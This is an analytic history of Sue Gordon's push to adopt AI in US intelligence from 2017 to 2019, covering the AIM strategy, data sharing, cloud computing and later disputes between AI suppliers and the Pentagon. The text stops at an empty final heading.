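# Sue Gordon on adopting AI in US intelligence, 2017–2019

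## Gordon's role in US intelligence and the record of her statements

Susan "Sue" Gordon is a former American intelligence officer who served as Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence (PDDNI), the second-ranking post in US intelligence, from August 2017 to August 2019. Gordon argued that US intelligence agencies could not keep up with the growth of data unless they built machines into their work. She sponsored a strategy for doing so, Augmenting Intelligence using Machines (AIM), published in January 2019. She also warned that artificial intelligence could add to analysts' burden, make mistakes nobody understood and give adversaries something new to corrupt.

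In Gordon's time the US intelligence community (IC) consisted of 17 organisations, among them the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency, which intercepts signals, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the other 16. Congress created it in 2004 because the agencies had failed to share what they knew before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Gordon, who was at the CIA then, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in July 2017 that at the time "I couldn't imagine why we needed something," but that having the FBI at the same table had changed her mind.

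### What the post allowed Gordon to do

While the Senate Intelligence Committee was considering her nomination as Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence (PDDNI), Gordon answered its *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Ms. Susan Gordon* in writing. Her replies give the plainest account of the job. By law, the PDDNI assists the Director and exercises the Director's powers when the Director is absent. In practice, the PDDNI also manages the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) day to day, and the heads of its components report to the PDDNI.

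That authority was more limited outside ODNI. The head of the CIA reports to the Director of National Intelligence, but Gordon wrote that "in practice it is more of a partnership". The National Security Agency, the NGA and the agency that runs the spy satellites are all part of the Defense Department, which shares their oversight with ODNI. Gordon saw the strength of the IC in these "line organizations" and described her task as enabling them while pushing them closer together. Dan Coats, the Director she served under, had compared his role to a head coach's, so in *Statement for the Record* (2017), prepared for the hearing, Gordon called herself the "assistant coach". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said when introducing Coats at the Aspen Security Forum that the Director's job had "far more responsibility than it has authority".

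In April 2018, Gordon told the GEOINT Symposium, the geospatial intelligence trade's annual gathering, that things would change "because I control the budget of the Intelligence Community". The audience applauded, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Building to Scale and “Creating Anew”*. Her Senate answers support a weaker claim. The agencies can spend money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorised it. A chief financial officer for the IC handles day-to-day requests to move funds. For the military's own intelligence programme, ODNI provides guidance on priorities, which the Defense Department considers when making budget decisions. ODNI had the most power over large purchases. When these involved national intelligence money, the Director decided whether they could move from one stage to the next. This is real influence, but most of it formally belonged to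 Coats. *Sue Gordon*, a later biography from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank where she became a fellow, says she "led the 17-member Intelligence Community", which is fair only if leading means coordinating.

The senators added somewhat to that influence. At the hearing, Richard Burr, the Committee's chairman, made Gordon personally responsible for completing IC ITE, the shared information technology programme that was to give the agencies common cloud computing and data services. He also worried that separate agencies were paying for the same work on big data, and wanted ODNI to prevent it. Gordon agreed, saying that there were times to let "a thousand flowers" bloom and times to advance purposefully and conserve resources, and that ODNI could help with the latter. A common plan for AI was therefore well within what Congress had asked of her. She could not order most of the agencies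 to follow such a plan, so whether they did would depend on persuasion, money and shared systems.

### From the CIA to the NGA

Gordon joined the CIA in 1980 as an analyst of foreign missile and space systems. She later became the first director of the agency's Office of Advanced Analytic Tools, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Great Expectations for Susan M. Gordon*. Her interest in software for analysts therefore long predates the AIM strategy.

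An episode in 1998 best explains her views on industry. The CIA feared that it was losing its technical edge as the internet grew, and wanted better search engines, safer ways to look things up online and faster ways to share the results. George Tenet, then its director, asked his team to find a way to bring in outside ideas. The result was In-Q-Tel, a private non-profit that the CIA funds to invest in young technology firms whose products the agencies might use. Burr credited Gordon with "designing and implementing" it. Gilman Louie, its first chief executive, told The Cipher Brief in 2019 that In-Q-Tel could not have existed without her. Robert Cardillo, director of the NGA, called her its "godmother" in NGA's *Intelligence and National Security Alliance Leader* when he introduced her as his new deputy. These are friendly witnesses speaking on ceremonial occasions, though none of them disputes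 that she helped create In-Q-Tel.

Gordon told the Senate that during and after the Second World War, the government gathered scientists into special research centres and kept their work for its own use. Later it paid companies to run small secret teams, on the model of Lockheed's Skunk Works. By the 1990s, firms that did not need the government were inventing things useful to spies, and an arrangement in which the government "held" the innovation no longer worked. In-Q-Tel was a way for the CIA to get access to technology it would never own.

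Gordon was deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) from 2015 to 2017. Private companies had begun to launch imaging satellites, and phones carried maps that only governments would once have had. The agency's director, Robert Cardillo, put Gordon in charge of its dealings with industry.

### The ideas in place before the nomination

Two talks from Gordon's years at the NGA show how much of her later argument existed before she had any responsibility for the whole IC. The earlier one survives as her own prepared text, *Deputy Director* (2016), for a conference held by the mapping software company Esri. Most of it is about computing and data infrastructure. The NGA was to move from its own computers to the IC's shared cloud within two years. It was also working on Structured Observation Management, a plan to extract every feature from every image and store it separately,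 so that analysts could search for objects without opening images one by one.

Gordon closed by listing what the NGA still lacked. Analysts needed to find patterns "not obvious without looking at the whole" of a large body of data, make sense of data that did not match in place or time, and anticipate events without a known starting point. She added a problem she called "data assurance", which was how to attach "some probability of correctness" to material from people who had not produced it for the government. Much useful material now came from such people, and the public would expect the government to have checked it.

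The terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" do not appear in this text or in The Cipher Brief's *Speed, Transparency and the Future of the NGA*, an interview from before the 2016 election. In that interview, Gordon named speed, data and integration as the agency's three biggest challenges and observed that there were "limits to what humans can just sort through manually". She had identified the problem before she settled on AI as the solution, so it is hard to read her later case for AI as an attempt to find a use for a fashionable technology.

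Gordon gave the second, better-known talk at a conference on Sea Island, Georgia, in the summer of 2017. It is harder to date than the first because The Cipher Brief, which hosted the conference, reported only that she spoke on "Wednesday". Its profile for her confirmation hearing on 19 July 2017 placed the event "earlier this summer", and its *Sue Gordon on Speaking Truth to Power, Including the President* (2018) described the April 2018 conference as her second. She probably spoke before 30 June, when *NGA Deputy Director Susan Gordon Nominated to Fill ODNI No. 2 Post* (Hoffman, 2017) reported her nomination, because The Cipher Brief introduced her only as the NGA's deputy director and did not mention a new job.

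At Sea Island she called data "the new black" and said that time was "our only competitor right now". She complained that a good idea today was a bad one tomorrow, yet the government took two weeks to decide whether to pursue it. The NGA already did about 90 percent of its mapping with commercial technology. Gordon wanted to go further, into partnerships in which the agency would supply data and companies would supply the tools for searching it. She imagined a "query-able Earth" that would make ordinary maps less interesting. But in 2016 she had told the Esri audience that the commercial tools then on sale would not meet future national security needs.

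By the July hearing, Gordon was naming AI explicitly. When asked where the IC had the most room to innovate, she answered with "artificial intelligence, automation, augmentation". Breaking Defense reported that Cardillo had created an NGA post that year with the same three terms in its title, to cope with a large volume of video that his staff were still working through largely by hand.

### What "AI" meant in 2017–2019

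Readers used to chatbots can easily misread Gordon's speeches, because intelligence officials at the time usually used "AI" to mean classifiers, programs that sort items into a fixed set of categories. Large language models were still mostly research projects during her term, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, more than three years after she left office.

To build a classifier for satellite pictures, people first label thousands of examples by hand, for instance as "aircraft" or "no aircraft". A learning algorithm then adjusts the program's numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The finished program gives each new picture a score for each category. Similar methods turned speech into text or picked out names in documents. A picture classifier can go through far more pictures than any team of analysts, but it cannot explain why an aircraft moved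 or process intercepted phone calls.

In an interview with The Cipher Brief while she was Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, Gordon said companies were still doing "relatively simple kinds of A.I. in single domains like computer vision". She needed "sense making", the work of relating different kinds of information and judging what they meant.

Even simple AI took extensive preparation. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that finding, cleaning, labelling and combining data made up 80% of the challenge, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Real Minds Gather to Discuss Artificial Intelligence at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference* (2019). He cited as achievements software to predict when military equipment would need maintenance and programs to assess flood damage.

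Government policy on AI was just as new. The Pentagon founded Shanahan's centre in 2018. President Trump signed the first executive order devoted to AI in February 2019, a month after the AIM strategy came out. ODNI did not publish ethical principles for the IC's use of AI until July 2020.

### The statements and how far to trust them

Gordon spoke often, and her words survive in very uneven condition.

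| Date | Occasion | Form in which her words survive |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Senate confirmation | Own text (written answers and prepared statement); official transcript of the hearing |
| April 2018 | GEOINT Symposium | Press report with quotations |
| 15 August 2018 | DoDIIS, a Defense Department conference on intelligence technology | Agency news story with quotations |
| January 2019 | Foreword to the AIM strategy | Own text |
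| Late March 2019 | University of Texas symposium | Press quotations |
| June 2019 | GEOINT Symposium | Press reports with quotations |
| June 2019 | Defense One Tech Summit | Second-hand press summary |
| 25 September 2019 | Kalaris conference, Georgetown University | Press reports; a video recording exists |

The Senate documents and the AIM foreword are the best evidence of what Gordon was prepared to put her name to, although staff usually help write such texts. The hearing transcript is also valuable because it records her spoken answers to questions about data and AI.

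For the speeches, readers depend on what reporters chose to quote. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote up the DoDIIS speech for its own news service, and the date comes from a photograph caption in Jackson's *Data is the new black* (2018). Two accounts cover the 2019 GEOINT keynote: C4ISRNET's *Why the intel community is at an inflection point with data* (2019) and Perez's *GEOINT is the Vehicle, National Security is the Outcome*, a magazine article that ODNI carried on its own site. Brody's *Sue Gordon* reports the Defense One remarks less directly, by summarising another outlet's report. The Texas symposium matters least here because the press quotations in the Clements Center's *Highlights and Media Coverage of the 2019 ISP Symposium “Intelligence in Transition”* concern the Chinese company Huawei and the security of 5G phone networks.

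Recurring phrases offer a rough way to check the reporters against one another. Gordon said "Data is the new black" at Sea Island in 2017, at DoDIIS in 2018 and in the Cipher Brief interview. At Sea Island she also talked of giving up "fixed points", a phrase that appears again two years later in Perez's article. Brody reports her describing threats "to and through information" in June 2019, and the Georgetown journal has nearly the same words in September. This agreement makes it likely that the reporters reported her recurring themes correctly, but it can't confirm a remark that only one of them recorded, such as the budget line.

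Gordon made her fullest remarks on the risks of AI at the Kalaris conference, nearly six weeks after she left office. She had resigned in early August, after it became clear that President Trump would not let her serve as acting Director once Coats stepped down, and she and Coats both left on 15 August. Breaking Defense's *IC Must Embrace Public Data to Use AI Effectively* (2019) and CSET's *U.S. Will Suffer Without Wiser AI Investment* (2019) both made clear that she was no longer in office. Her remarks at the conference are evidence of her own opinion, informed by two years in the job, and not of ODNI policy.

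Gordon opened the conference alongside Ellen McCarthy, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau. The Georgetown journal summarised their remarks together, writing that "they" spoke of benefits and "they" noted dangers, so only the statements it quotes from Gordon or assigns to her by name can safely be attributed to her. Watching the recording, which Georgetown's Center for Security Studies put online, could settle who said the rest.

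## The case for AI: more data, less time and no technical monopoly

Gordon made her case for AI in separate statements between 2017 and 2019. Together, they form one argument: data grows faster than the agencies can hire people to read it, whoever understands and acts on events first has the advantage, and owning the technology no longer keeps the United States ahead because rivals can get it too. At the Defense One Tech Summit in June 2019, she concluded that "we are going to have to make machines integrated into all our processes". Corrigan quoted her in Nextgov's *Spy Agencies Turn to AI to Stay Ahead of Adversaries*, which ODNI later posted on its website.

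### Three turning points

Earlier that month, in her keynote to the GEOINT Symposium, Gordon said that intelligence had passed through two "inflection points" and had reached a third, C4ISRNET reported. During the Cold War, governments held the information that mattered, and the agencies built special tools to get it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, individuals held more and more of it. The agencies responded by investing in cyber operations, and state and local governments also became their partners and customers. The third inflection point was the present, a time of "ubiquitous technology, of digital connectedness and data abundance".

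Satellite photography shows how much had changed. In a 2017 speech, *Small Satellites Big Data*, NGA director Cardillo described Corona, the first series of American spy satellites. In 1960 a Corona satellite dropped its film in a canister, which an aircraft caught over the Pacific, and President Eisenhower saw the pictures six days later. By 2017 the company Planet had 190 satellites, each smaller than a carry-on suitcase, and was close to photographing the whole Earth every day.

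Gordon's three periods are slightly too simple. Corona's first mission covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy flights together, and Cardillo described the effect as going overnight "from famine to feast". Abundant imagery was therefore not entirely new in 2019. The bigger change was that people outside government, who could not have bought satellite images in the 1960s, had them too by then. According to Perez, Gordon told the GEOINT audience about a student who had asked how 38 North, a research programme that studies North Korea partly through commercial satellite images, influenced American policy on denuclearisation.

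### More data than people can read

In July 2017 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked Gordon in writing about the quality of the IC's analysis. She replied that it was improving, but that "we cannot grow the analytic workforce to meet the exponential growth of data". Asked what she would do about it, she wrote that analysts had to become "data swimmers", people who could use tools to find their way through large bodies of data. She wanted their work to shift from reporting events towards anticipating them.

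Neither answer mentions AI. Gordon named it only in reply to a question about research, when she praised the NGA's work on automation and AI for handling imagery. The growth of data is by itself a reason to buy better software of any kind, but the case for AI in particular depends on what the data consists of. An ordinary search program can find a name in a typed report, but it can't find an aircraft in a photograph unless a person or a classifier has already labelled the image.

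Much of the IC's new material was of this kind. In NGA's *GEOINT 2017 Symposium* (2017), Cardillo said that a single sensor in one combat theatre collected as much data each day as three full seasons of American football games in high-definition video. A CIA spokesperson quoted in Trajectory's *The Algorithm Age* said that thousands of terrorist videos went online daily. Neil Wiley, head of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that analysts considered only "a fraction of the potentially relevant information", according to FedTech's *How the Intelligence Community Plans to Use AI* (2018). Hiring more people wouldn't fully solve this, even with unlimited money. Dawn Meyerriecks, the CIA's director of science and technology, said at the same event that people who watch images for hours get worse at it.

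Agencies have never needed to read everything, and most of the new data is worthless to them, but nobody can tell which part is worthless until someone or something has looked at it. How much this matters depends on how much an agency is willing to miss. Gordon set a very high standard, which ODNI adopted as the goal of its AI strategy: "If it is knowable, and it is important, then we know it."

### Testing the numbers

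*The AIM Initiative*, ODNI's AIM strategy, gives two figures for the growth of data. One is a forecast by Cisco, the network equipment company, that global web traffic would rise from 1.2 zettabytes in 2016 to 3.3 zettabytes in 2021. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.) That is a 2.75-fold increase, or about 22% a year. With a flat workforce, the data per analyst would grow by the same factor. If the workforce grew by 5% a year, the data per analyst would still more than double. Flat staffing was a reasonable guess in 2017, when Gordon described the IC's resources as "stagnant or declining", although Congress had just lifted its caps on civilian posts.

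Web traffic is only a rough proxy for intelligence data, however, and could be wrong in either direction. If a million people stream the same film, it counts a million times in the traffic, though there is only one film to watch. Spy satellite images and intercepted radio signals, on the other hand, may never cross the public internet. Cardillo said in 2017, without explaining how he reached the figure, that there might be a million times more geospatial data within five years, which would mean nearly sixteenfold growth every year.

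The other figure is more striking but much weaker evidence. ODNI wrote that, according to Cardillo, the NGA's director, the agency would need over 8 million imagery analysts by 2037 to process all its imagery. The consultancy Deloitte calculated that this was more than five times the number of people in government with top-secret clearances. But in June 2017 Cardillo had made a narrower claim, about what it would take to go "manually" through the *commercial* satellite images the NGA expected over the next 20 years. In August he dropped "commercial", and in the strategy ODNI dropped "manually" as well. He had also called hiring eight million people "clearly not a viable solution". In 2018 he announced that the NGA intended to apply automation to all its imagery by the end of the year, as Trajectory's *Destination* (2018) reported.

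So the 8 million figure assumes that people look at everything and never get any faster. Small changes to that assumption make a large difference:

| Assumption about productivity | Analysts needed |
|---|---|
| People do everything by hand at the 2017 pace | 8 million |
| Machines take over 75% of the work, the NGA's goal for its video analysts' tasks | 2 million |
| All work speeds up as much as coastline mapping did | 160,000 |

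The last row uses Beachfront, an NGA program that drew the coastline of a river delta from satellite images in under six minutes, where an analyst would have needed five hours. That is a fiftyfold gain on one fairly simple task, and nobody should expect the same gain on every task.

Cardillo's numbers are also inconsistent. If a millionfold increase in data required eight million analysts, eight could have handled all the data in 2017. He must have been counting different things or rounding loosely.

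Gordon's premise holds even if neither number is right. Data growth of 22% a year would cancel out even a fourfold gain in analysts' productivity in about seven years. Agencies would have to keep improving their tools or leave more and more unread.

### The advantage of being first

Intelligence loses value with time. A photograph showing where a mobile missile launcher stood last week is of little use to a pilot looking for it today. According to Trajectory Magazine, Gordon told the 2018 GEOINT Symposium that the IC had to know "a little bit more a little bit faster". In *Intelligence at the Highest Levels*, a Cipher Brief interview from her time in office, she said the purpose was to let leaders "act before events dictate".

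She applied the same thinking to war. In August 2018 she said she cared about outcomes rather than technology, and one outcome she named was that no American or allied service member should ever be at a disadvantage because an enemy used data better, according to C4ISRNET's *Here are the intelligence community's top 6 priorities* (2018). By June 2019 she was predicting that "the one who is fastest and cleverest will win", as MeriTalk quoted her.

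"Cleverest" matters here as much as "fastest". In the same speech, Gordon asked her listeners to let big problems "remain messy for a while", because people who tidy them up too soon put them "in the same old boxes". Wiley made the related point that the standards for written assessments require analysts to state how confident they are, which sources they had and what they assumed. Software that finds a picture in seconds doesn't do this for them, and Gordon warned that it could leave them with more material than they could make sense of.

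The speed argument is therefore strongest for searching and for warning of an attack, and much weaker for slow questions such as what a foreign leader intends. This is a problem for Gordon's conclusion, because "all our processes" covers both. ODNI was more careful in the strategy, where it considered full automation only for "well-defined processes" and otherwise wanted machines to assist people. Meyerriecks's description of AI as a "sidecar" to good analysts is closer to what the premises support.

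### The uses Gordon cited

Gordon could point to agencies that were already using AI. In August 2018 she said that the NGA was using it to automate image processing, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI*. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, used it to detect activity in live streams that combined several types of intelligence, and to automate some tasks of its scarce and expensive collection systems. OODA Loop reported similar examples from one of the IC's deputy chief information officers, who added that the National Security Agency was using AI to improve its processing of human language.

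After leaving office, Gordon told Breaking Defense that AI was helping to identify voices in communications and to find things of interest "in wide swaths of data". She credited Cardillo with showing the IC that "AI could work". She said that network security was only a beginning, and that the IC was trying to be a "fast follower" of industry in facial recognition. A few months later, Defense One's *Spies Like AI* (2020) listed more modest uses, including scanning the news, alerting ships to changing conditions and speeding up the National Security Agency's compliance work.

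Several officials described these examples independently, and they are good evidence that the agencies were using AI, but much weaker evidence of how well it worked. None of the officials said how often the programs missed something or raised a false alarm, and Cardillo's coastline example gives the time saved but not the accuracy. Nearly all the uses also involve finding or sorting things. The NRO's combination of data streams comes closest to the "sense making" Gordon wanted, but she described it as a way to detect activity, which doesn't amount to explaining it.

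### Does everyone have the same technology?

"Every technology is available to everyone," Gordon said at the Defense One summit. She made the same point more cautiously in her foreword to the AIM strategy, writing that "rapid global technological democratization" threatened to erode capabilities only American intelligence had once had. In the strategy, ODNI also noted that adversaries had the same tools and employed experts from the same universities. It put private investment in AI at $26 billion to $39 billion worldwide in 2016, far more than the government's. Gordon had already told the Senate that commercial growth was driving the government away from building its own special systems, "and it should".

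Equal access complicates Gordon's case, because if every rival can adopt the same AI, adopting it only stops the United States from falling behind. A lasting lead has to come from something rivals lack. Gordon thought it would come partly from skill in using the tools and partly from data. In the Cipher Brief interview, she said that whoever "owns and can command the data" could make the world transparent. So ownership still mattered to her, but she cared more about owning secret data than owning software.

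Putting use ahead of access had some support at the time. Mike Bender, who directed a National Security Agency laboratory for analysis, said in 2018 that AI was developing faster than the agencies could train people to use it, according to FedTech. But access to technology was not quite as equal as Gordon's sentence suggests. The CIA was planning a cloud computing system for the IC that it expected to cost "tens of billions" of dollars, according to the Nextgov article that quoted her. Few countries could afford the computing power to run AI on that scale.

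By late 2026 AI had in one respect spread further than Gordon described. Chinese companies were publishing "open-weight" models, which let anyone download the numbers that determine how the model behaves and run it on their own machines. Almost any intelligence service could therefore obtain them. In a November 2026 report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as users.

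The very best models are an exception. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, from more than two dozen sources, that the two companies had internal models so powerful that many employees doubted they could ever release them safely. Outsiders may also find it harder to catch up with models they can't use. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities its developers had extracted from American models, which they can't do with a model that nobody outside the laboratory can query.

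Gordon's claim therefore holds for AI that companies have released, but not for the most advanced AI. If two agencies both run downloadable models, the one with better data and better-trained people should outperform the other, much as she argued. But an agency with access to an unreleased model could have an advantage that skill alone would not overcome. Private companies decide who gets that access, so an intelligence service that relies on commercial AI, as Gordon wanted, has to negotiate for it.

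## The AIM strategy: shared data, cloud computing and commercial AI

Gordon wrote very little of the AIM strategy, though people associate it with her. She and Coats each signed one of its two forewords, and she supplied the strategy's motto about knowing whatever is knowable and important. She was also to be an executive sponsor, together with a committee of the agencies' deputy heads. A team from ODNI, the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the NGA, the NRO, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's intelligence office produced the document, so its objectives and rules on sharing are ODNI's words.

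Gordon ends her foreword by inviting feedback, which is fitting because she could not give most of her readers orders. ODNI also wrote that it wanted the implementation plan to be "the IC's plan" and not one it had drawn up for everyone else. But the team came from the large agencies, and the small intelligence offices inside the Treasury and the Energy Department had nobody on it.

Several agencies already had AI projects, and ODNI gave practical reasons for joining them up. The agencies were competing for the same few machine-learning experts. They also needed large sets of labelled examples, which another agency might already hold, and they all relied on shared computing.

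### The four investments

ODNI put the digital foundation and data first, as "immediate and ongoing" work. An agency can't train a classifier on images that only another agency can access. So the agencies were to open their data to many analytic tools, agree on standards for labelling it, build training sets for every intelligence discipline and keep buying up-to-date hardware. They were also to learn more about how foreign governments used AI. ODNI warned that AI was "not a substitute" for this groundwork, which is slow, expensive and easy to postpone when agencies can buy a finished product.

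The strategy's second step, in the "short term", was to adopt commercial narrow AI. Narrow AI solves one problem with one kind of data, such as recognizing faces or translating text. Companies had already paid to develop such programs, so buying them was the quickest way to put AI into use. The IC had much less to spend than these companies, and ODNI described its AI investment as a fraction of the Defense Department's.

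In the medium term, ODNI wanted to fund technology that companies had little reason to build. This included AI assurance, which establishes that a system is reliable and hard to tamper with, and multimodal AI, which relates several kinds of data. ODNI gave the example of matching a spoken description of an event to the right part of a video, which requires a program to measure how similar words and pictures are. Another example was speech recognition that uses both the sound of a voice and the speaker's lip movements. An intelligence agency might similarly want to connect an intercepted conversation with drone footage. Multimodal AI had to come after the work on data because the recordings and footage usually belonged to different agencies.

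The strategy called for agencies to adopt commercial AI in the short term, but the main investment in checking it came later. ODNI recognized the risk and wrote that agencies had to address assurance "in parallel with" the systems. It also put some assurance research under the first objective. Even so, an agency that moved quickly could follow the timetable and use software for years before anyone had a good way to test it.

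Basic research on sense-making came last. ODNI thought people and machines needed a shared model of a situation, including the goals and intentions of those involved, and that combining several sources to answer one narrow question was not enough. It expected neither existing nor planned investment to produce such a model.

Companies moved faster than this sequence assumed. By 2026 they were selling general-purpose models that handled text, images and sound together, so agencies could buy much of what ODNI had planned to develop under the third objective. But agencies still couldn't buy a model trained on secret satellite images and intercepted signals. To get one, they needed to share data with one another, which was the first objective.

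### The AIM Center and the search for staff

ODNI planned an AIM Center where AI specialists from across the IC would build prototypes quickly with industry experts. It also proposed many ways to find such specialists. Agencies would pay for students' education in return for service, recruit people before they graduated, and exchange staff with companies. They would also give security clearances to more university researchers. Some new recruits could do useful unclassified work while they waited for their clearances.

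Gordon discussed the same problem at the University of Texas in March 2019, in *Developments in technology and its influences on national security and intelligence* (2019), an episode of the LBJ School of Public Affairs' *Policy on Purpose* podcast. She said she could compete with anyone for a person's "first five years", because government gave young people more purpose and responsibility than other employers did. After that, she said, the bureaucracy wore them down, and companies now wanted mathematicians who once had few options besides codebreaking. She proposed letting people move in and out of government instead of expecting thirty-year careers.

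Later evidence suggests that the hiring plans fell well short. ODNI had wanted agencies to "stop competing internally" for talent. In April 2024, ClearanceJobs reported in its coverage of a speech by John Beieler, ODNI's chief AI officer, that agencies often poached technical staff from one another. FedScoop reported that the Justice Department's chief AI officer named recruitment and retention as the FBI's biggest obstacle to using more AI and blamed pay. Gordon's five-year bargain might help supply junior people, but it does little about pay for the experienced engineers who would have to supervise them.

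### Who owns a trained model?

IC ITE already had a principle that data was an asset of the whole IC. In the strategy, ODNI extended this principle to trained models, the examples used to train them, and any rules or algorithms that captured what experts knew. If one agency spent a year training a program to recognise a type of missile launcher, the others were supposed to build on that work rather than start from nothing.

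Under the same rule, ODNI wrote, an agency that could not share its training data could still share the model. A second agency would get a program that recognised the launcher, but not the secret photographs used to train it. This is a sensible but imperfect compromise, because someone who questions a model cleverly can sometimes recover pieces of its training data.

Gordon went further at the Kalaris conference in September 2019, when she no longer had to negotiate with the agencies. According to Breaking Defense, she said data owners would have to understand that "they don't actually own the data". She argued that the people who collected information should not decide how others used it, or even how to collect it, because collection had to start from the intended use. She wanted customers such as the State Department to ask for what they needed instead of accepting what they were given.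 She also said combining data streams cost "way too much" and should cost nothing.

Gordon applied this argument to outsiders as well. In Nextgov's *Spy Agencies Must Work Through AI’s Ethical Issues, Former Leader Says* (2019), she urged intelligence agencies to work with people they "don't know how to trust yet" and to give weight to information from companies and civilian agencies. "We cannot have the world knowing more than we know," she said. She suggested that a new centre outside the IC might handle unclassified data better, since the intelligence agencies found it so hard to use.

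Gordon was right that an agency can't ignore most of the world's information and still claim to know whatever is knowable. But in 2016 she had said the NGA still needed a way to attach a probability of correctness to outside material. Without one, an analyst can only disregard data from an unfamiliar source or take it on faith, which an adversary could exploit.

### The cloud underneath

This sharing doesn't work if each agency keeps its data on separate machines, so Gordon treated IC ITE as close to compulsory. According to Perez, she told the 2019 GEOINT Symposium, "If your solution doesn't work with it, you are not on team national security." She added that if the IC was building it badly, the audience should explain how to fix it.

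The CIA already had a cloud hosted by Amazon Web Services. Nextgov found in contracting documents that the agency was planning a larger, multi-layered one to give the whole IC storage and analytic tools. In November 2020 the CIA chose Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM to supply it. They compete for individual orders, so the agencies don't depend on a single company for computing power.

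It is harder to judge how ready the foundation was in 2019. ODNI wrote in the strategy that its investments in IC ITE had "paved the road" to using the IC's data at machine speed. Eight months later, in Nextgov's paraphrase, Gordon called for a major overhaul of outdated systems that could not manage so much data. The most likely explanation is that some agencies had moved to the cloud and others hadn't. The Treasury's intelligence office was still moving to the cloud when auditors examined it in 2024.

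### Sharing against secrecy

There is a serious case for keeping data separate, because a person with access to a shared collection can steal all of it, and the more complete the collection is, the more damage a single theft does. The Senate Intelligence Committee raised this concern in 2017 when it asked Gordon, under the heading "WikiLeaks and Information Sharing", whether sharing had spread too far beyond people with a "need to know".

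Gordon answered that the IC should adopt a "trust, but verify" approach rather than step backward. This meant giving more people access while recording what they did and detecting misuse as close to real time as possible. She also wanted employees to classify less, because the IC has to pay to track and store every secret.

A year later she told CyberScoop that she worried about security "all the time", but not especially about the cloud, because a more connected system was easier to monitor. The interview followed "Vault 7", a leak of the CIA's hacking tools for which a former CIA employee was convicted in 2022. The leak shows how much damage one insider can do, but he worked for the agency whose secrets he took, so keeping the agencies' data separate would not have stopped him.

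AI makes verification harder in one respect. Security staff look for odd behaviour, such as an account that opens thousands of files in an hour, but a program that trains on whole collections does this constantly, which can hide theft. On the other hand, a program could search restricted files and show an analyst only that something relevant exists, leaving a person to decide whether to release it. This would be better than giving every analyst the files.

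"Trust, but verify" is reasonable where the monitoring works, but it is dangerous if an agency shares data first and plans to add the monitoring later. ODNI allowed for some caution by promising to honour need-to-know rules, provided agencies didn't use them as an excuse to limit sharing "unnecessarily". But it didn't say who would decide which limits were necessary. If the agency that holds the data decides, that condition changes very little.

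### Following industry, and suppliers who refuse

Gordon expected the government to remain behind industry in AI for some time. At the Kalaris conference, she said that it trailed companies in most fields, so agencies should become "fast followers" and adopt new tools soon after they reached the market. This required quicker purchasing, for which ODNI had proposed prize competitions and agreements to trade government data for algorithms. ODNI also wanted faster security approval, since buying a program in a month helps little if the agency must then wait a year for permission to run it on a secret network.

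Intelligence agencies that follow industry's lead in AI also need companies willing to work with them. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to process drone imagery "so the people can understand it", as Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2018) put it. Google was one of the contractors. When its employees found out, thousands signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned, according to the radio programme On the Media. Google decided not to renew the contract.

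In the Texas interview, the dean of the LBJ School of Public Affairs read back Gordon's best-known response, an offhand remark to *Wired*: "it's adorable that they have morals now", when Google was using technology that "the Department" had built for it. Gordon said she had thought the *Wired* interview was over, but that the remark was what she believed.

The jibe has some basis, because the internet grew out of a Defense Department network, but that history doesn't settle what a company ought to sell today. Her next remarks were more considered. She would have added, "I believe in America. I can wait." She thought Google's progress helped the country even if it never worked with the Pentagon, and she preferred "living in a country where they can make that choice". She even wondered whether companies should now lead on some matters of national security, with the government supporting them.

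Waiting seems at odds with her warning at Sea Island that time was "our only competitor". It was feasible in 2019 because many firms could build a picture classifier. In this case it also worked, since Google was one of the CIA's cloud suppliers the following year.

Google hadn't wanted the work, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to supply the Pentagon. It asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

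Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called Anthropic "woke", according to an article that Simple News Channel (2026) reposted. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The firm also reported that the appeals court's majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

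That argument could apply to almost any AI supplier. A company that hosts or updates a model can change how it behaves, and a fast follower wants regular updates. An agency can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own machines, but the best of those come from Chinese companies. It can also demand unconditional terms, as the Pentagon did, and accept that some suppliers will refuse. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so losing one in 2026 does far more harm than losing Google did in 2018. Because several of the largest intelligence agencies are part of the Defense Department, its disputes over terms also affect the IC.

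Gordon's policy did not provide for this. She assumed that companies and the government would come to see themselves as "in the same business". If they don't, an agency that wants the best commercial AI has to settle the conditions before it builds its work around the product.

### What became of AIM

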